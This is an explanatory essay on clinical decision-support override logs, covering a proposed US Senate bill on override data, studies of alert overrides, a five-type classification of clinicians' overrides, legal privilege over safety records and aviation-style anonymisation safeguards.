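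## Who should see the record of overrides, and what can it show?

An analyst can count what happened to a hospital's flagged dialysis patients only if the hospital has recorded what staff did after each alert. A useful record includes the score, the time, the ward, the patient, what the clinician did and why. It can show that a tool fails at night or for one group of patients. A manager can also use it to see which nurse disagrees with the software most often. The designers of the psychotherapy training tool feared that managers would misuse its scores, and an override log creates the same risk. Nurses who expect to be watched may follow alerts they doubt, or enter the reason least likely to attract attention, which makes the log less reliable as evidence about the tool.

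### What the Right to Override Act would restrict

The federal bill that would protect clinicians who reject AI outputs also covers the records of their decisions. The U.S. Senate text defines "override data" as any data about whether people followed or departed from a tool's outputs. This includes automatic audit data and figures for one clinician, a group or a particular tool. A record showing that a nurse accepted every alert would therefore count as override data.

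The bill would require employers to have a policy that prohibits sharing override data about a specific clinician, or about a group if people could reasonably infer who its members are. An employer could share such data only when telling a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in that patient's care, or in a civil, criminal or administrative action that involves malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. The bill would also let employers review the "performance outcomes" of the tool itself.

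A hospital could therefore count how many of its sepsis alerts were right, but a manager could not post a ranking of nurses in the staff room. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether many uses between these two would be allowed. If sharing means any disclosure from one person to another, an analyst could not warn the safety officer that one nurse had missed several cases of sepsis. If it means only disclosure outside the hospital, every manager could read the log.

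The bill also does not limit collecting or viewing the data. It is unclear whether a manager who opens the log himself has shared anything. If he has not, the nurse would have to rely on the bill's separate ban on punishing overrides, which would not help her if he gave her a lower rating for accepting too many alerts.

### Three nurses on a night shift

Suppose three nurses cover a ward at night, and the hospital reports that night staff dismissed all 30 of their sepsis alerts in March. The report contains no names, but each nurse must have dismissed every alert she received. If they had dismissed 27 of the 30, anyone who knew that each nurse had received ten could work out that each had dismissed at least seven. If one nurse went on leave in April and the dismissal rate fell to 60%, her manager might blame her for the higher rate in March, although the patients had changed too.

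The hospital probably couldn't share any of these figures under the bill, because anyone with the rota knows who was working. A strict reading might also bar figures for a ward of 40 nurses, since the rota identifies them too. A better test would be whether a figure reveals what any one person did.

The usual remedy is to combine small groups, but this can hide the fault the hospital is looking for. Perhaps the night nurses dismissed all 30 alerts because laboratory results reach their ward late. If staff on five other wards dismissed 90 of 150 alerts, including the night nurses' 30 would raise the dismissal rate only from 60% to 67%.

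A large organisation can more easily search its override records without naming staff. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff in Mayo Clinic hospitals during the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent alert, a warning that nobody had verified a patient's home medications, was overridden 99% of the time. It often appeared because a physician had opened the medication list before the pharmacist finished with it.

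Overrides of another alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April. Most came from one location. The team found no fault in the software and no recent change to it. A focus group that included clinical staff and managers from that site explained the increase. Mayo had recently ended universal masking, and the alert, designed for infection control administrators, was interrupting bedside nurses who considered the task outside their scope of practice. The team recommended sending the alert only to the administrators.

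These alerts are simpler than a machine-learned sepsis score, and Al Wahsh and colleagues did not test whether the changes benefited patients. But sorting the overrides by role and location was enough to find the problem, and the team needed a conversation rather than a list of names to explain it.

### Five reasons for an override

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides overrides into five types, each calling for a different response. Its examples come from the care of long-term illness, where software might recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure.

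- **Context.** The clinician knows something the software doesn't, for instance that the patient hasn't been taking his medication. The developer should add the missing information to the data.
- **Judgment.** The clinician and the software have the same information but disagree. An experienced doctor might reject the drug because the patient's potassium is too high. The software should learn from this disagreement.
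- **Workflow.** The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient at this visit. The software should not learn from this, though managers may need to find her more time.
- **Protocol.** A local rule takes priority, such as one that requires a cardiologist's approval. The software should take the rule into account.
- **Capability.** The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug might refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. He needs support, such as a safety checklist and a dosing schedule.

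Hart's refusal to give the fluids would be a context override if the software hadn't accounted for the dialysis catheter. Most entries in a log are harder to classify, because clinicians don't label their overrides by type. Singh and colleagues would infer the type from what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, her colleagues' responses to similar advice and any reason she gave. They would record a probability for each type, since an override can fit more than one.

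The reasons clinicians give for overrides are often poor evidence. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode. They typed their own explanation 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

Even sensible reasons may not fit the five types. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports 742 overrides of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of these overrides, the clinician planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who wants to repeat a measurement may distrust the first reading or just be putting off the decision until she has more time.

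The label reviewers give an override determines whether it counts against the software ("judgment") or the clinician ("capability"). The clinician should be able to see the label and dispute it, especially if the person who chose it also bought the software.

Yang and colleagues want clinicians to justify both overriding and relying on AI when the stakes are high, but warn against excessive documentation. Asking for reasons in both cases is fairer than asking only those who disagree, which lets a busy nurse avoid paperwork by following the alert. A hospital with many alerts could ask for a reason in a random 10% of cases, which might reduce meaningless entries like "CCCC".

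### What 200 overrides can hide

Suppose staff dismissed 200 of a hospital's 250 sepsis alerts in one month, and reviewers then found out why staff had dismissed them and which of the patients had sepsis after all.

| Type | Overrides | Typical case | Patients who had sepsis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | 90 | The patient's heart is racing because he has just had physiotherapy | 3 | Let staff enter recent activity |
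| **Judgment** | 40 | A doctor thinks the same results point to dehydration | 4 | Review the threshold and the model |
| **Workflow** | 30 | Nobody is free to take blood | 6 | Provide more staff at busy times |
| **Protocol** | 25 | A surgeon must see the patient before any tests | 1 | Send the alert to the surgeon |
| **Capability** | 15 | The nurse isn't confident about taking blood from a central line, a tube in a large vein | 5 | Train the nurse and send help meanwhile |

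Clinicians overrode 80% of alerts, but only 40 of the 200 overrides were cases where the clinician had the same facts as the system and disagreed with it. Another 70 were made for reasons of workflow, protocol or capability, which were unrelated to whether the alert was right.

The override rate would also be a poor measure of improvement. Suppose the supplier added the missing context, and the alert stopped appearing for the 87 patients in that group who didn't have sepsis. If staff otherwise behaved as before, they would still override 69% of alerts, even though the most common problem had been fixed.

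Workflow and capability account for fewer than a quarter of the overrides but 11 of the 19 missed cases of sepsis, so the most common problem is not the most dangerous one. A hospital that saw only the 80% override rate might ask the supplier for fewer alerts, which would not help those 11 patients, who needed someone to take their blood. Another hospital could have the same override rate with the 90 and the 15 reversed, and it would gain much more from training its staff than from changing its software.

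### When software learns the wrong lesson

Software that learns from overrides can make the same mistake as a hospital that looks only at the override rate. Singh and colleagues call it "suppression bias" when a system learns to stop giving correct advice because many clinicians find it difficult to follow. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians refer heart failure patients to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to start the recommended drug. A system that counts every response equally learns to recommend referral instead, and patients wait longer for a treatment that would have helped them. A sepsis alert that learned equally from all 200 overrides might similarly stop flagging patients with central lines.

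Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the decision in question. Each clinician has an estimated capability, *κ*, between 0 and 1, and her response has a weight of

*β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*,

where *β*₀ is the weight that everyone gets and *β*₁ sets how much skill adds. Treating the weights as votes simplifies their method but shows how it works. Suppose the 35 unsure clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who start the drug have 0.9. If *β*₀ is 0.1 and *β*₁ is 1, the votes are 15 for the drug and 10.5 against, so the advice survives. If *β*₀ is 0.5 instead, the votes are 21 for and 24.5 against, and the good advice disappears anyway. The remedy works only if someone chooses suitable weights.

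It could also discount the objections of a clinician who is right. The system estimates her capability partly by how well its own model of good care predicts her decisions. If she keeps rejecting bad advice, it may rate her as less capable and give her objections less weight. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity, and would test the finished model against patients' outcomes and reject it if the actions it rated higher were associated with worse results. This test requires careful analysis, because a very ill patient may do badly whatever the doctor chooses.

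Once the system stops giving a piece of advice, nobody can accept or override it, so the log contains no evidence of the mistake. The hospital would see few overrides and might think the system was working well. Singh and colleagues recommend periodically testing the suppressed advice and comparing the system's recommendations with medical guidelines.

The method has to track individuals because it estimates each clinician's skill. The proposal also includes a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which areas. The dashboard is meant for training, but a supervisor could use it for discipline, and the Senate bill would probably prohibit giving supervisors access to it. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Altitude, a company that runs a system of this kind in live care, and they had not yet reported any validation of the method. The five types are still a sensible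 way to read a log, but the weighting is unproven.

### Override records in court

A patient who sues may want the log too. The article *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (2018) warns emergency physicians that a skilled lawyer can present an unexplained override as negligence. It advises them to record their reasoning, using the patient's notes if the software has no field for it. A nurse who wrote "examined patient, alert, no fever, just finished physiotherapy" would be much easier to defend than one who wrote "false alarm".

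Hospitals also have to decide how much of the record to keep. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer for health systems, suggests asking whether an AI output materially informed a clinical decision. Confidence scores may be useful for audits even if they don't belong beside the clinician's note. Keeping too much creates legal risk, but a hospital that deletes its logs may destroy evidence a nurse needs to defend herself.

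In the United States, *§ 299b–22* of the U.S. Code protects safety analyses that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that studies errors. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses, and licensing boards can't use them to discipline anyone. Employers may not punish staff for reporting such information in good faith. The law doesn't cover medical records, other original records or information that exists separately from the reporting system. A court could therefore probably see the raw override log, but not necessarily the hospital's analysis of why nurses dismissed the alerts.

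Hospitals can't be sure in advance which documents a court will protect from disclosure. National Law Review reports that a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld privilege in July 2025 for documents that a hospital had produced solely for its safety system. A New York court ordered a health network to disclose documents it had claimed were privileged, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026).

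The privilege can also work against clinicians. BayCare, a Florida health group, fired Dr Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for its files on doctors who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the files. In *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit held that he had applied the wrong legal test and told him to reconsider. A nurse punished for an override would similarly want evidence that colleagues had dismissed just as many alerts without punishment. The Senate bill's exception for legal action would let the hospital share such data, but it doesn't clearly remove the privilege.

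### Safeguards and their costs

Airlines faced a similar problem with flight recorders, which can reveal both a dangerous approach to an airport and the pilot who flew it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a voluntary programme in which airlines and pilots share combined data with the agency after removing identities. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) states that the agency will not use data from approved programmes to take enforcement action against airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, only a "gatekeeper" within the airline can see details that might identify the crew. The gatekeeper represents the pilots, usually through their union.

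A hospital could replace names in its override log with codes and let a gatekeeper chosen by the nurses hold the key. If one code stood out, the gatekeeper could ask that nurse what happened without telling her manager. The comparison with aviation is limited because flight software flags readings outside a set range, whereas an override may be exactly what the patient needed.

The confidential reporting to an independent organisation that Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends protects the hospital's identity, but doesn't by itself hide a nurse from her own employer. Each safeguard leaves a different gap:

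| Safeguard | Whom it protects, and how | What it loses or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Codes instead of names** | Analysts can follow one clinician's pattern without knowing who she is | In a small team, the rota and the patient's details may still identify her |
| **Separation from personnel files** | Managers can't use the log in appraisals | A supervisor may not learn that someone needs training |
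| **Independent analysis** | The clinician's own managers don't handle the raw log | It costs more, and outsiders may misunderstand how the ward works |
| **Protected reporting** | Staff and hospitals can discuss errors with less fear of lawsuits | Injured patients and punished clinicians may lose evidence |
| **Figures for large groups only** | Nobody can single out one clinician | The hospital may miss a fault on a small ward or one person's unsafe practice |

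The last loss can be serious. Suppose 20 nurses each receive 50 sepsis alerts in a year, seven of them correct. Nineteen of the nurses each wrongly dismiss one correct alert. The other dismisses all 50 without examining anyone, and so misses all seven cases. Together they miss 26 of 140 cases, compared with 20 if she had been as careful as her colleagues. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, so the group figure would not expose her. A coded log would, because it would show seven missed cases out of seven under one code. Her override rate would be less revealing, because if her colleagues dismissed every false alarm, their rate would be 88% and hers 100%.

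The hospital should decide in advance how many missed cases would require the gatekeeper to identify a nurse. Suppose careful nurses miss one case in seven on average. With a limit of three, at least one of 20 careful nurses would be identified through bad luck in about three years out of four. With a limit of five, this would happen in about one year in 50. Reviewers should then check whether the nurse examined her patients, not why she disagreed with the software. A single case of serious harm could also justify a review.

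The Senate bill might prevent this, because it has no exception for a safety review. A hospital could perhaps name the nurse to her licensing board, because a case there is an administrative action, but not to a senior colleague who could retrain her. Congress could fix this by defining "sharing" and allowing disclosure to a reviewer who has no control over the nurse's pay, shifts or promotion.
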